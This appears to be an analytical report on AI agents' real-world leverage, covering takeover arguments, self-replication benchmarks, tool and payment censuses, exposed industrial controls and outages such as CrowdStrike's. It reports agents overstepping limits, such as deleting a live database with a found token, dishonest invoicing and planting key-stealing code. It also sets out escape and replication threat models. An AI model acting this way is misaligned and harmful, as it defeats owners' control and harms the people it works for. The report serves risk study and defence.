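Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reject the second premise in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that an AI much more intelligent than people would not need to control physical equipment itself, because it could get people to do physical work by paying, persuading or deceiving them. They also argue that nobody can list in advance all the methods such an AI might find. A chess player facing a far stronger program can likewise be confident of losing without being able to predict its moves.

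*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply to Vermeer's team, makes a similar objection. An AI could steal from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and use the money to hire people to do whatever it needed. It might also manipulate social media and the press so well that people would not try to resist. The reply calls RAND's conclusion "vastly overconfident" for leaving this out, but concedes that the scenario is speculative and that calculation would do little to settle the question.

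The strength of the objection depends a good deal on how many people the AI would need and what they would know. If a plan requires 200 helpers and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 98%. If the AI can make each task look innocent enough to reduce each helper's chance to 0.1%, the overall chance falls to about 18%. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superhuman AI to be very good at making tasks look that innocent. Doubters usually think that a large physical project would be hard to disguise.

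#### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, answer worries of this kind in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) by distinguishing an AI's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. A capable system doesn't automatically get power over important things. Organisations normally test a system on minor tasks and give it a larger role only if it proves reliable, so an AI that pursued strange goals should reveal them long before anyone let it run a chemical plant.

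They also favour putting defences where harm would occur. A supplier of dangerous materials that checks its customers stops a human criminal as well as an agent, and the check still works if the agent's training has failed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan accept that AI will probably keep improving quickly, but expect the speed of its effects to depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence.

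This reply works well for power that organisations knowingly hand over, but less well for power that an agent takes. PocketOS never decided to trust an agent with its live database, but the agent deleted the database with a token it had found. Organisations also don't always widen access as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, particularly if a competitor is moving faster.

Withholding actuators still makes sense, though for a more modest reason than the original argument gives. An agent that has to work through people needs more time and money, and more people get a chance to refuse. That is probably a considerable obstacle for today's agents. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding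 what they do, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

### Can agents get money, computers and accounts?

To hire people, an AI would first need money and an account to pay them from. It could keep running despite its owner's attempts to shut it down only if it also had computers that the owner didn't control.

The UK AI Security Institute built RepliBench (2025), a set of 20 tests of the skills an AI would need to copy itself across the internet. The tests include passing a bank's identity checks for new customers, buying computing power from a cloud company, obtaining a model's weights, installing a copy on a new computer and keeping that copy running.

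According to the UK AI Security Institute, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the tests. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The top models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing copies and keeping them running.

An AI would have to get through every stage without anyone noticing, so a 60% average doesn't mean a 60% chance of escape. If it had a 60% chance of passing each of four stages, it would pass all four about 13% of the time. It could try again after a failure, but each attempt would give defenders another chance to notice. The tests are also simplified versions of the real tasks, and the institute had seen no model try to copy itself spontaneously.

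#### Earning money

Agents do badly when they have to earn money from real customers. In late 2026 Andon Labs had three leading models start five businesses each, and all 15 lost money (*Make Me a Million-Bench*). In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, Faisal (2026) reports that each business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, a browser and email, and that the agents could not get help from people or approach strangers to find customers.

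GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business, and sold nothing. It spent little on advertising and refused to accept websites' terms of service, according to Faisal. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but lost about $203 per business. Gemini 4 Neon made one sale and lost about $256. Few new companies run by people make a profit in their first three days either, so the test is better evidence of how fast agents can earn money than of whether they ever could.

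Agents look more capable in simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, models run a simulated vending machine business for a year, and GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of about $15,500. Agents have much longer to succeed in the simulation, but it can't fully reproduce the difficulty of finding real customers.

Agents seem better at spending money on computing than at earning it. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 481*, describes FrontierML, a set of 21 tasks in which an agent receives $10, $50 or $200 to produce a working AI model. It can rent computers, buy data and choose how to train the model. Stronger agents reliably produced better models when they had more money.

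*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes how an agent could combine earning and spending. The agent would receive payments in a cryptocurrency wallet, which anyone with the right cryptographic key can control without proving who they are. It would use the money to pay for its model and servers. Once its savings passed a set amount, it would rent another server and install a copy of itself there.

The design works only if an agent earns more than it costs to run. Bottleneck Labs reports that its seven agents used about $2,800 of computing in 72 hours, or roughly $133 a day each. Without income, an agent that had to pay this out of its $300 would have run out of money in just over two days and could not have paid for a copy.

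None of these trials tested how much an agent could steal. The invoices from the Qwen agent suggest that at least one model will try dishonest methods when honest ones fail. Poor results in lawful business are therefore only weak reassurance about an agent that breaks the law.

#### Copying without money

An AI could also avoid paying for computers by breaking into other people's. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, tested this possibility for Anthropic on cheap devices with small computers inside, such as smart ovens and the boxes that connect televisions to the internet. A small model with nine billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried.

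Small models could already do many of the separate steps involved in spreading, but made mistakes when combining them. In simplified tests, GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will reach that level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and that small AI systems able to spread this way may follow soon after.

They expect such a system to spread slowly, with the number of copies taking days to double. If it doubled every three days, one copy would still become about 1,000 in a month. Defenders could stop the growth by cleaning about a fifth of the infected devices every day, since the number would otherwise rise by 26% a day. That may be difficult with devices in people's homes, because no single company can switch them all off and most owners would never notice the infection.

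An AI that spread like this would not need a bank account or human helpers, which is why the table lists transacting as only worsening the risk of escape. It would not have much power at first, because a television box can run only a small, slow model. But some of the devices are physical equipment. A copy running on a smart oven might be able to turn on the heat, unless the manufacturer has kept the heating controls separate from the computer that connects to the internet.

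## What studies of agent tools and actions have counted

Two large studies from early 2026 measured what agents can reach in practice. Stein, at the UK AI Security Institute, counted the tools that developers publish for agents, while Anthropic examined the calls that agents make to their tools. About 65% of the downloads Stein tracked were for tools that change something, but Anthropic found that fewer than one call in 100 appeared to be irreversible.

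### A census of published tools

Stein found 73,338 candidate MCP servers on GitHub and on Smithery, a directory of servers. Stein removed duplicates and entries with no stars, GitHub's version of "likes". Stein then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to remove entries that were only documentation or unrelated code, and also excluded servers whose descriptions had no clear list of tools. That left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, or about nine tools each.

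The same model sorted the tools into perception, reasoning and action, following the CAISI taxonomy. To check the model, 14 people with advanced degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 examples without seeing its answers. They agreed with it 81% of the time. Stein also calculated Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement between raters on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.7 for sorting tools into the three categories, which is fairly good. It was only 0.3 for whether a server gives access to an open environment, such as the whole web, or a narrow one, such as a single company's calendar, so results about open environments are less reliable.

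Perception tools made up 50.6% of the total, action tools 36.0% and reasoning tools 13.4%.

Stein also collected monthly download counts from NPM and PyPI, two sites that distribute software packages, because a published tool may go unused. Only 3,854 of the servers had download records. Weighted by downloads, the share of action tools rose from 27% in November 2024 to about 65% in February 2026. Most of the rise came from tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer.

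Downloads measure use only roughly. Stein treats one download as one use of every tool on the server, so a person who installs a browser server only to read web pages also adds to the count for clicking and typing. Some people install a server again on each new machine, and others connect to a remote server and download nothing. Stein warns that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out.

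The results also depend heavily on 13 popular servers, which account for 79.3% of NPM downloads. If the model misclassified every tool on a server with 10% of all downloads, the share of action tools would be off by ten percentage points.

Tools for software development and other computing work make up 67% of the published tools, and servers for this work receive 90% of downloads. The growth in action tools therefore probably comes mostly from tools that make digital changes, such as editing files and running code. It doesn't show that agents now spend most of their time buying things or running machinery.

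### The growth in payment tools

Stein found 47 servers with payment tools in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026, about 34 times as many. The number of public tools of all kinds grew about 36-fold over the same period, from 4,888 to 177,436. Payment servers seem to have grown about as fast as public tools overall, although this compares a count of servers with a count of tools.

Publishing a server has also become much easier. Stein found signs that a coding agent had helped write 62% of the new servers in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025. A developer can now produce a payment server in an afternoon, and nobody may ever install it. Still, monthly downloads of all servers rose from about 80,000 to 14 million over roughly the same period, so the growth wasn't only in unused code.

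Claude graded each server from 0 to 4 to identify those that handle payments: 0 if it was unrelated to payments, 1 if it only displayed payment information, 2 if it could create a payment request, 3 if it could pay through a company such as Stripe, and 4 if it could pay directly, for instance by sending cryptocurrency. Stein describes the 1,578 servers as able to carry out payments, but the chart's caption refers to servers with "any tools for payments", so the total may include some that can only display payment information or request a payment. Human raters agreed with Claude's grades 83% of the time, with a kappa of 0.42.

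The count also leaves out many agents that could pay for something. Stein's instructions to the model give Desktop Commander, which can run commands and operate a mouse and keyboard, as an example of grade 0. An agent with Desktop Commander could buy pallet labels from any shop where its user is logged in, though grade 0 makes sense in a count of specialised payment tools. Payments can also bypass MCP. Bank Underground's *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026) lists the Agentic Commerce Protocol and the Universal Commerce Protocol as standards for agent payments, alongside the Agent Payments Protocol.

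The figures are most useful as an early warning. Stein did the payment count as part of a trial with Britain's financial authorities, who worry about cryptocurrency because it offers fewer ways to reverse a payment. A regulator who sees many new tools for sending cryptocurrency can ask companies about them before they are widely used.

### Tools for physical equipment

Stein's classification includes a class for "physical extensions", such as robots and laboratory equipment. The breakdown by type of work suggests that public tools of this kind are rare: 664 tools support industrial and agricultural work and 199 support energy and power systems, together about 0.5% of the total.

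This is only a rough guide to actuation. A tool that reads a factory's production schedule belongs under industrial work but moves nothing, while a tool that steers a drone might appear under another heading. Public directories are also a poor place to look for tools that control equipment, because a company that connects an agent to its own refrigeration controller has little reason to publish the connection. Stein accepts that private systems may contain higher-stakes tools than public ones. The public tools for high-stakes occupations usually handle less critical tasks, such as medical tools that can process images but not authorise prescriptions.

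### Nearly a million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines a random sample of 998,481 calls that customers' agents made through the company's public API. Claude read each call with the instructions and conversation leading up to it, then judged what safeguards were in place, whether a person was involved and whether anyone could reverse the action. It also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Anthropic's researchers could not read the customers' data because of privacy rules, but they checked Claude's judgements against internal data where they could.

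According to Claude, 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. About 8,000 calls in the sample, or 0.8%, appeared to be irreversible actions.

The 73% figure is probably too high. When the researchers checked Claude's answers, they found it was nearly always right when it answered that no person was involved, but it sometimes reported a person who wasn't there. This could happen with an agent that screens customers' messages, for example, because the people who wrote the messages aren't supervising it.

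Human involvement was also less common in harder work, appearing in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic saw a related pattern in its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions, while people who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. This works well for a bad edit, which the user can undo, but not for an email that has already been sent.

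Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June 2026 that relying on a person to oversee every agent action was "unlikely to be realistic", as Seers (2026) reported for Reuters.

If people were involved in irreversible calls as often as in other calls, about 2,200 of the 8,000 irreversible calls had no person involved. The overall percentages don't show the true number, which could be far lower if customers take more care with irreversible actions, or higher if those actions tend to come from agents that run alone.

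"Irreversible" doesn't mean harmful either. Anthropic's example is an email to a customer, and most such emails do no damage.

### Risk scores and kinds of reach

Anthropic grouped similar calls into clusters and published the average scores for some with especially high risk or autonomy. Five of them cover all four kinds of reach:

| What the agents did | Kind of reach | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
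| Traded cryptocurrency for profit | Binding transaction | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Installed fixes on live web applications | Digital change | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Showed patients' medical records to users | Reading | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Moved sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | Actuation | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Planted hidden code to steal API keys | Digital change | 6.0 | 8.0 |

Risk scores do not rise steadily from reading to transacting to actuating. Trading scores much lower than showing medical records, and the highest score in the table belongs to a digital change. The trading agents also had a lower risk score than the agents that moved chemicals, despite having far more autonomy.

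These scores are weak evidence for any ranking. Claude assigned them using its general judgement, without fixed criteria for each level, and Anthropic treats them only as a way to compare actions. An action that scores 4.4 isn't necessarily twice as dangerous as one that scores 2.2. Anthropic also chose these clusters because they were extreme. It included the trading cluster for its autonomy, so other transactions might have scored higher for risk.

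Some of the actions may not have been real. Anthropic can't tell whether the trades went through, and it believes many of the attempts to steal data were security tests. The laboratory could also have been a simulation.

An average can also hide a dangerous call. If 99 trades score 2 and one scores 10, the cluster's average is 2.08. To protect privacy, Anthropic left out clusters with too few calls or customers, so an unusual use at a single factory wouldn't appear.

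Judging each call separately can also understate the risk of a call that makes a later, harmful one possible. The PocketOS agent searched some files, found a token and then deleted a database. The search made the deletion possible, but someone who saw only the search would probably have given it a low risk score. Anthropic has no reliable way to link a customer's API calls into a complete session.

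### Why the percentages differ

Stein's and Anthropic's results can both be correct because they count different things. Suppose developers publish two servers. The warehouse server has four tools, three of which are actions: ordering stock, paying invoices and changing the set point. A weather server has 12 tools, all read-only. Nine companies install the warehouse server and one installs the weather server.

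At one of the nine companies, the agent reads the temperature log every ten minutes, which comes to 1,008 calls a week. In the same week, it places five orders, pays five invoices and changes the set point twice.

| What someone counts | Total | Actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools published | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| Tools installed, by Stein's method | 48 | 27 | 56% |
| One agent's calls in a week | 1,020 | 12 | 1.2% |

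If one of the two set-point changes thaws the fish, only 0.1% of the calls cause irreversible physical damage, but that damage may cost the company more than all the other calls combined. A small percentage of irreversible calls is therefore reassuring only if each one can do little damage.

Stein's data show a similar gap between published and installed tools. Servers from registered companies, such as PayPal and Microsoft, provide about 5% of the tools but account for 58% of the downloads. Another cause of the gap between installed tools and irreversible calls is that most actions can be undone. A coding agent may edit the same file 50 times in an hour, and its user can restore any earlier version.

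Repeated edits also affect Anthropic's percentages. Because the company sampled individual calls, an agent that makes 500 edits counts 100 times as much as one that makes five bank transfers. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls. The 0.8% figure is a share of calls, so it doesn't measure what share of agents ever do something irreversible.

Stein could not observe private tools or what agents did with public ones, and says the method will stop being useful if agents start building tools whenever they need them. Anthropic could observe calls to private tools, but only from agents running on its own models, and it could not see whether a customer's staff reviewed an action afterwards. Neither study measured how much money or equipment each agent's credentials covered, which an owner would need to know to estimate the agent's leverage.

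### Later data from 2026

OpenAI has published comparable data on how often its products use tools. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied Codex, the company's agent for coding and office work. They counted turns, each consisting of one user request and everything the system does in response. In the week before 11 June, 60.3% of turns in Codex used at least one external tool, compared with 21.9% in ChatGPT. These figures don't separate reading a file from deleting one. The study also sorted requests by the result the user wanted, such as working code or a document, but this doesn't reliably show what the agent changed along the way.

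Their data also helps explain why human involvement is hard to measure. At some point that week, 28.6% of the OpenAI employees who used Codex had five or more agents working at once. Someone running five agents is involved in all five jobs but may read very few of the individual calls.

Anthropic's June Economic Index report rates how much people leave to Claude on a scale from 1 to 5, so its scores can't be compared with the earlier ones. Anthropic (2026) found that people gave Claude more autonomy in Claude Code than in its chat and office products, even for the same kind of work. A blog post or article typically took 13 rounds of discussion in the chat and office products, but a single prompt in Claude Code.

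A larger census of tools followed in October. Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, gathered servers from 17 marketplaces and found 1,328,233 tools, 7.5 times as many as Stein. Much of the difference comes from the method. Tang and colleagues included several large Chinese marketplaces and some projects with no stars. They also took the tools from the servers' source code, while Stein relied on written descriptions, which may not mention every tool. They found about 12 tools per server, compared with Stein's nine. Because the methods differ, comparing the two totals does not give a growth rate for the number of tools between February and October.

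The choice of categories matters just as much. Tang and colleagues put 15% of tools under software development, whereas Stein put 67% under computing work. Stein's category covers information technology in general, but Tang and colleagues have separate categories for infrastructure, artificial intelligence, data and the web. Agents may therefore have moved away from computing work much less than the two percentages suggest.

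Tang and colleagues also measured how many tools do the same job. They sorted 953,172 tools into 58,915 capabilities, about 16 tools each, and 98.5% of the tools had at least one alternative. In a check of 200 tools, 87% were in the right group. One group contains 18 tools for sending email through Gmail. An agent with all 18, connected to the same account, could do little more than an agent with one.

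## Why the number of connected systems is a poor measure of leverage

Counting duplicate tools, such as the 18 for Gmail, can make an agent look more powerful than it is. Counts of industrial equipment on the internet have the same weakness. They can also greatly understate an agent's leverage, because one login may control more equipment than a hundred thousand separate connections.

### What an internet scan finds

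In *All that Glitters is not Gold*, Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis (2025) searched the public internet for industrial control equipment, such as the small computers that run pumps, boilers and production lines. They used data from Censys, a company that regularly scans the internet, and looked for 17 *protocols*, the sets of rules such equipment uses to exchange messages. In January 2025, they found 156,630 addresses that used at least one of these protocols.

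Each protocol has its usual *ports*, which are numbered channels for incoming messages, and some scans count every address where one of those ports is open. When Mladenov and colleagues tried this cruder method, they got about 23 times as many addresses as with their stricter search. The extra addresses belonged to non-industrial systems, mostly unrelated services that happened to use the same port number, along with some simple decoys.

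Careful scans also produce different counts. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (Rodda and Mavroudis, 2025) found 68,243 devices, less than half as many. The study searched for 15 protocols using Shodan, a search engine that checks fewer ports than Censys.

### Decoys

About a quarter of the 156,630 addresses probably had no machinery behind them. Mladenov and colleagues suspected that 39,866 were *honeypots*, decoys that imitate industrial controllers so that security researchers can watch how intruders behave. Leaving out the addresses they were least sure about lowers the share of suspected decoys from 25% to 21%.

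Some decoys could be recognised because they kept the default settings of known decoy software, such as the serial number 88111222. Others were in commercial data centres, where a pump controller would be out of place. A decoy may also have dozens of open ports because it imitates many kinds of device, whereas nearly 90% of all the addresses had ten or fewer. To check the method, the researchers put two of their own decoys online, and the method identified both. An energy company in northern Europe also confirmed that a device the researchers had classed as real was real, and that the company had exposed it by accident.

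The method would still miss a decoy that has a single open port and sits on a factory's own network, and it would wrongly reject a real controller whose owner connects it through a data centre.

Decoys distort trends too. Between April 2024 and January 2025, the total rose by 12%, from 139,876 addresses to 156,630. But the number of suspected decoys nearly doubled, while the number of apparently real devices fell by about 2%. Almost all the new decoys used one protocol, which engineers normally use to find faults in software. Anyone tracking only the total would have reported that the amount of exposed equipment had risen, when it had probably fallen slightly.

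### Duplicates

Internet providers often give a customer a new address after a power cut or when the old address expires. Between January and April 2024, 33,869 apparently real devices disappeared from Mladenov and colleagues' results and 45,106 new ones appeared, although the number on each provider's network hardly changed. Most were probably the same devices at new addresses. Merging the lists from the two scans would give about 155,000 devices, even though neither scan found more than 120,000.

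One way to remove duplicates is to identify each device by its serial number or other fixed details. Dodson, Beresford and Thomas (2019), in *Industrial Control Systems*, did this with three weeks of Shodan data from December 2018. The data included 111,873 responses in EtherNet/IP, a protocol common in factories. Removing bad data left 24,087 responses, from which they identified 9,040 separate devices. Of these, 70 looked like decoys, which left 8,970 devices, or 8% of the original number of responses. The true number of devices may be higher, because some send too little information to be told apart.

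Dodson and colleagues classed less than 1% of these devices as decoys, while Mladenov and colleagues suspected that about 13% of the EtherNet/IP addresses in their 2025 data were decoys. A real increase in decoys may explain some of the difference, but Dodson and colleagues looked mainly for the default settings of common decoy software and expected to miss some decoys.

### Which devices take commands

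A real device may only report information. Mladenov and colleagues found 7,769 apparently real addresses that used a protocol for measuring fuel levels in tanks. A stranger could use such a gauge to learn how much fuel is in a tank, which could help a thief, but couldn't use it to pump the fuel out.

Other systems can take commands but require a login. Censys' *Turning Off the (Information) Flow* reports that in October 2024 its researchers found 399 control screens for American water systems, all running the same software. Of the 399, 95 required a login to see anything and 264 let anyone watch but not change anything. The other 40, about 10%, let anyone with a web browser take control.

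That 10% doesn't apply to other equipment. Censys' *Research Report*, which covers a different set of screens for American water systems, found that anyone could operate nearly half of them without a login. Modbus, the most common protocol in Mladenov and colleagues' results, has no way to check who is sending a command.

A login also can't fully protect a device unless the device's software is secure. Rodda and Mavroudis found about 1,200 controllers of one model that still had a flaw made public in January 2018, more than seven years earlier. The flaw could let an outsider run code on the controller.

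### Local limits and trivial effects

Even a device that accepts commands from strangers may be unable to do much harm. An interlock like the warehouse's second thermostat would block the most damaging commands, and an internet scan can't detect the interlock if it has no network connection.

The device may also control something unimportant. Censys shows a screen of valves, pumps and temperature readings that looks like a valuable target but belongs to a brewery, and notes that a device using Modbus could even be a Lego project. It found more than 40,000 exposed control devices in the United States. Over half used protocols for managing buildings, and Censys considered only 18,000 likely to control industrial systems. But building controls can be important too, since they may run the heating in a hospital or the cooling in a fish warehouse.

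Some danger remains after these discounts. CISA (2024) warns that intruders can use exposed screens to disrupt water utilities and force staff to run them by hand. Rodda and Mavroudis cite FrostyGoop, a malicious program that used Modbus commands in 2024 to turn off the heating in Ukrainian apartment buildings.

Mass attacks on industrial control devices had not happened by 2020, although researchers had been predicting them for nearly a decade. Dodson, Beresford and Thomas (2020), in *When will my PLC support Mirai?*, tracked more than 10,000 exposed devices and suggested that their variety might be one reason such attacks had not happened. An attacker who learns to control one model still has to work out how to control the next. This variety may offer less protection against an agent that can quickly write a new program for each model.

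### From 500 megawatts to 10

In an invented example, a scan finds 100,000 electric heaters that use 5 kW each, which appears to put 500 MW within an intruder's reach. But only 80% of them are real, 25% of the real ones accept commands from outside, and 10% of those lack an effective local limit, which leaves 2,000 heaters using a total of 10 MW.

| Heaters counted | Number | Power |
|---|---|---|
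| All those in the scan | 100,000 | 500 MW |
| Real heaters | 80,000 | 400 MW |
| Real heaters that accept commands | 20,000 | 100 MW |
| Those with no effective local limit | 2,000 | 10 MW |

The intruder can therefore switch 500 × 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 10 MW, or 2% of the apparent total. Power is a better measure here than the number of heaters. According to *Protecting the Grid against IoT Botnets of High-Wattage Devices* (2018), earlier research showed that suddenly switching many such appliances could make a grid's frequency unstable and cause power lines to fail one after another. But a change of 10 MW would have little effect on a grid carrying 30,000 MW.

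The least certain percentage limits how accurate the result can be. Researchers can estimate the share of decoys and can often test whether a device asks for a login, but they can't see local limits from outside. The result would be 50 MW if half of the heaters that accept commands had no effective limit, but only 2 MW if 2% had none.

The calculation also assumes that the remaining heaters are of average size. If they were mostly industrial units of 50 kW, the same 2,000 would draw 100 MW. A company wanting a serious estimate would have to look at the largest units one by one.

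### One console, 200,000 heaters

A *control point* is an account, console or update channel that lets someone command many systems. Suppose a manufacturer has a console that can switch any of the 200,000 heaters it has sold, each of which draws 5 kW. An agent with a login to that console has one connection, but it can command 200,000 × 5 kW = 1 GW, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. That is 100 times what the intruder could switch after finding 100,000 heaters one at a time.

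Most of the earlier discounts don't apply. The manufacturer knows the heaters are real, and it designed them to follow commands from the console. Local limits may not help much either, because an ordinary limit checks only whether a command is safe for one heater, and the danger comes from turning on all of them together. A better limit would delay each heater's response by a random time of up to ten minutes. The load would then rise by about 100 MW a minute, which would give the grid's operators a chance to respond.

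The 1 GW figure is still a maximum. On a mild evening many heaters would already be off, so a command to switch everything off would have less effect. Grid operators also keep spare capacity in case a large power station fails.

Scans also find control points, but these look like any other device. Some of the 40 water screens that anyone could operate were simple menus, while at least one covered an entire county's water system. Rodda and Mavroudis note that a screen may give access to a controller that has no public address, in which case a scan counts only the screen. Scans also miss equipment on private networks, just as Stein's census of tools misses private integrations.

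A browser can also be a control point. In a list of the warehouse agent's tools, "browser" is one entry, but the agent can use it on every site where the manager is logged in. These might include the bank, the payroll service and a website that adjusts the cooling in all the company's warehouses. According to Stein, general-purpose action tools like this expand what an agent can do more than any other kind of tool. Counting the saved logins would be better than counting the browser once, but a login to a newspaper would still count as much as one to the bank.

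### The CrowdStrike update

In July 2024 an update sent through a single channel caused one of the largest computer outages ever. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers and watches for attacks, and it regularly sends out small updates that tell the software what to look for. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the update that caused the outage to Windows machines at 04:09 UTC on 19 July.

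The update contained 21 input fields, but the software on the machines expected 20. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) explains that this mismatch made the software read beyond the memory it was supposed to use, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike had introduced the feature behind the update in February, and earlier updates of this kind had worked as expected.

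Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed in the CrowdStrike outage, less than 1% of all those running Windows. The disruption was large for such a small share because CrowdStrike's customers are mostly large organisations, and many of the machines ran services that other people depended on. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and banks, broadcasters and hospitals lost the use of important systems.

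*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* measured some of the damage by monitoring hospitals' internet services from outside. It found disruptions at 759 American hospitals, affecting nearly 1,100 services. Of those services, 631 were either unrelated to clinical care or impossible to classify, so the total overstates the effect on patients. But it also omits computers that hospitals use only internally, which outside monitoring can't detect.

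The update reached the machines within minutes. CrowdStrike withdrew it in less than an hour and a half, but that didn't revive the machines that had already crashed. Many couldn't start up properly to receive a correction, so someone had to repair them by hand. About 99% of the Windows machines running the software were back online by the evening of 29 July, ten days after the update, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024).

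No agent was involved, and nobody intended any harm. An agent with permission to publish such updates could make the same mistake, even though an inventory of its connections would list only one update channel.

### The grounding of November 2026

CrowdStrike's channel sends instructions to computers, but a network that only carries information can also stop physical operations. For example, on 13 November 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, stopped departures across the country at about 3:30 p.m. Flights did not resume until 8:15 p.m.

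Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) gives the agency's account. A flood of data, with about 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds, made old equipment on the FAA's network unstable. This disrupted radar feeds and radio communications at 17 of the 22 centres that direct aircraft between airports. The excess traffic came from a radar site in Texas and a radio site in Arkansas, where L3Harris, which operates the network, had been installing a new router. The network recovered after L3Harris blocked both sites.

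Officials found no sign of a cyberattack and have not blamed AI, but the exact cause is less clear. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed a router that failed during routine maintenance (Boggs, 2026, *What caused the FAA ground stop?*). CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026) cites unnamed sources who described a network update that led to a reboot and a crash. The FAA said in its statement that it and L3Harris were still investigating.

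The failure delayed more than 10,000 flights, according to *Legacy tech issue led to FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Konkel, 2026). Airlines also cancelled 12,462 flights that day, though the FAA says the ground stop did not directly cause all of them.

The router did not control any aircraft. An agent that could only change its settings could make digital changes but not control physical equipment, and a list of the agent's connections might show only one piece of office-like equipment in Arkansas. But controllers need radar and radio to keep aircraft apart, so the FAA had to stop departures when it could no longer rely on them.

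The same event shows why leverage depends on which kind of harm is meant. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the stop began, and all of them landed safely. Some radar and radio channels kept working, so controllers could still track aircraft and talk to pilots. A fault at two sites severely disrupted flight schedules across the country but caused no reported injuries.

### Why averages hide shared failure

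Suppose a food company has 1,000 cold stores, each with its own controls, and each has a 1% chance of losing its stock in a given year. If the failures are independent, the company loses the stock in 10 stores a year on average (1,000 × 0.01). The chance of losing the stock in more than 20 stores in a year is less than 1 in 500, and the chance of losing it in all 1,000 is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero.

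A rival also has 1,000 stores, but it controls them all from one console. Each year there is a 1% chance that the console sends a command that thaws everything, and nothing else ever goes wrong. The rival's average loss is also 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 stores a year, but it loses nothing in most years and all 1,000 stores at once about once a century on average.

The averages are the same, but the companies face very different risks. When ten stores fail, the first company can move deliveries to the other 990, and its customers may hardly notice. The rival could go bankrupt, and the shops it supplies might have no frozen food for weeks.

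Past records make this worse. Over ten years the first company will probably lose about 100 stores' worth of stock, while the rival has about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of losing nothing. A manager who compared the two records would probably recommend the console. Similarly, before July 2024, CrowdStrike's customers could infer very little from months of successful updates about the chance that one would crash every machine.

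Most real systems have both independent and shared failures. If each store has a 0.9% chance of failing on its own and the console has a 0.1% chance of thawing them all, the average loss is still almost exactly ten. But the company now has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing everything, and its ordinary losses don't reveal that risk.

Agents can share a weakness without sharing a console. Stein points out that many agents run on the same few language models, so a fault in a widely used model could affect every agent that runs on it at once. If 1,000 companies each give an agent control of one cold store, each agent has only one such connection, but a bad update to the model they share could lead them all to make the same mistake in the same week.

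Control points can also spread repairs, so this isn't a reason to get rid of them. After Censys reported the exposed water screens, the US Environmental Protection Agency contacted the company that made the software, which then helped its customers secure them. The number of screens that anyone could view or operate fell from more than 300 to fewer than 20 in about seven months. After a router function caused the flood, the FAA turned that function off on about 60 similar routers as a precaution. If those had been 60 unrelated systems, each repair would have needed its own investigation.

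Sending commands in stages can also make a control point safer. If the rival's console had to send each new command to ten stores and wait a day before sending it to the rest, a command that thawed the fish would probably affect ten stores instead of 1,000. CrowdStrike adopted staged releases for this type of update after the outage. Staging works less well for urgent security fixes, because each day of waiting leaves the other machines open to attack.

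### What to record instead

An owner who wants to know an agent's leverage could replace the count with a short record of six things. For the warehouse agent, it might look like this:

| What to record | The warehouse agent | Can the owner measure it today? |
|---|---|---|
| Control points | A credential for one building's cooling; an account with Northern Fish | Mostly, by checking what each login allows |
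| Kind of command | Reads logs, orders and pays for stock, changes set points | Yes for narrow tools, poorly for a browser |
| Limits | Set points from −25 to −18 °C; at most 60 pallets an order | Yes, by sending forbidden commands in a test |
| Reversibility | Set points at once; orders if the supplier agrees; thawed fish never | Partly, by practising a recovery |
| Shared dependence | All the rooms use the same controller software | Only partly |
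| Response time | About four hours between the alarm and serious warming | Yes, by holding a drill |

The record is most useful for estimating how much damage an agent could do through one control point before someone stopped it. For example, even with the 60-pallet limit, ten orders placed overnight could cost the company £1.2 million, which a count of tools would not show.

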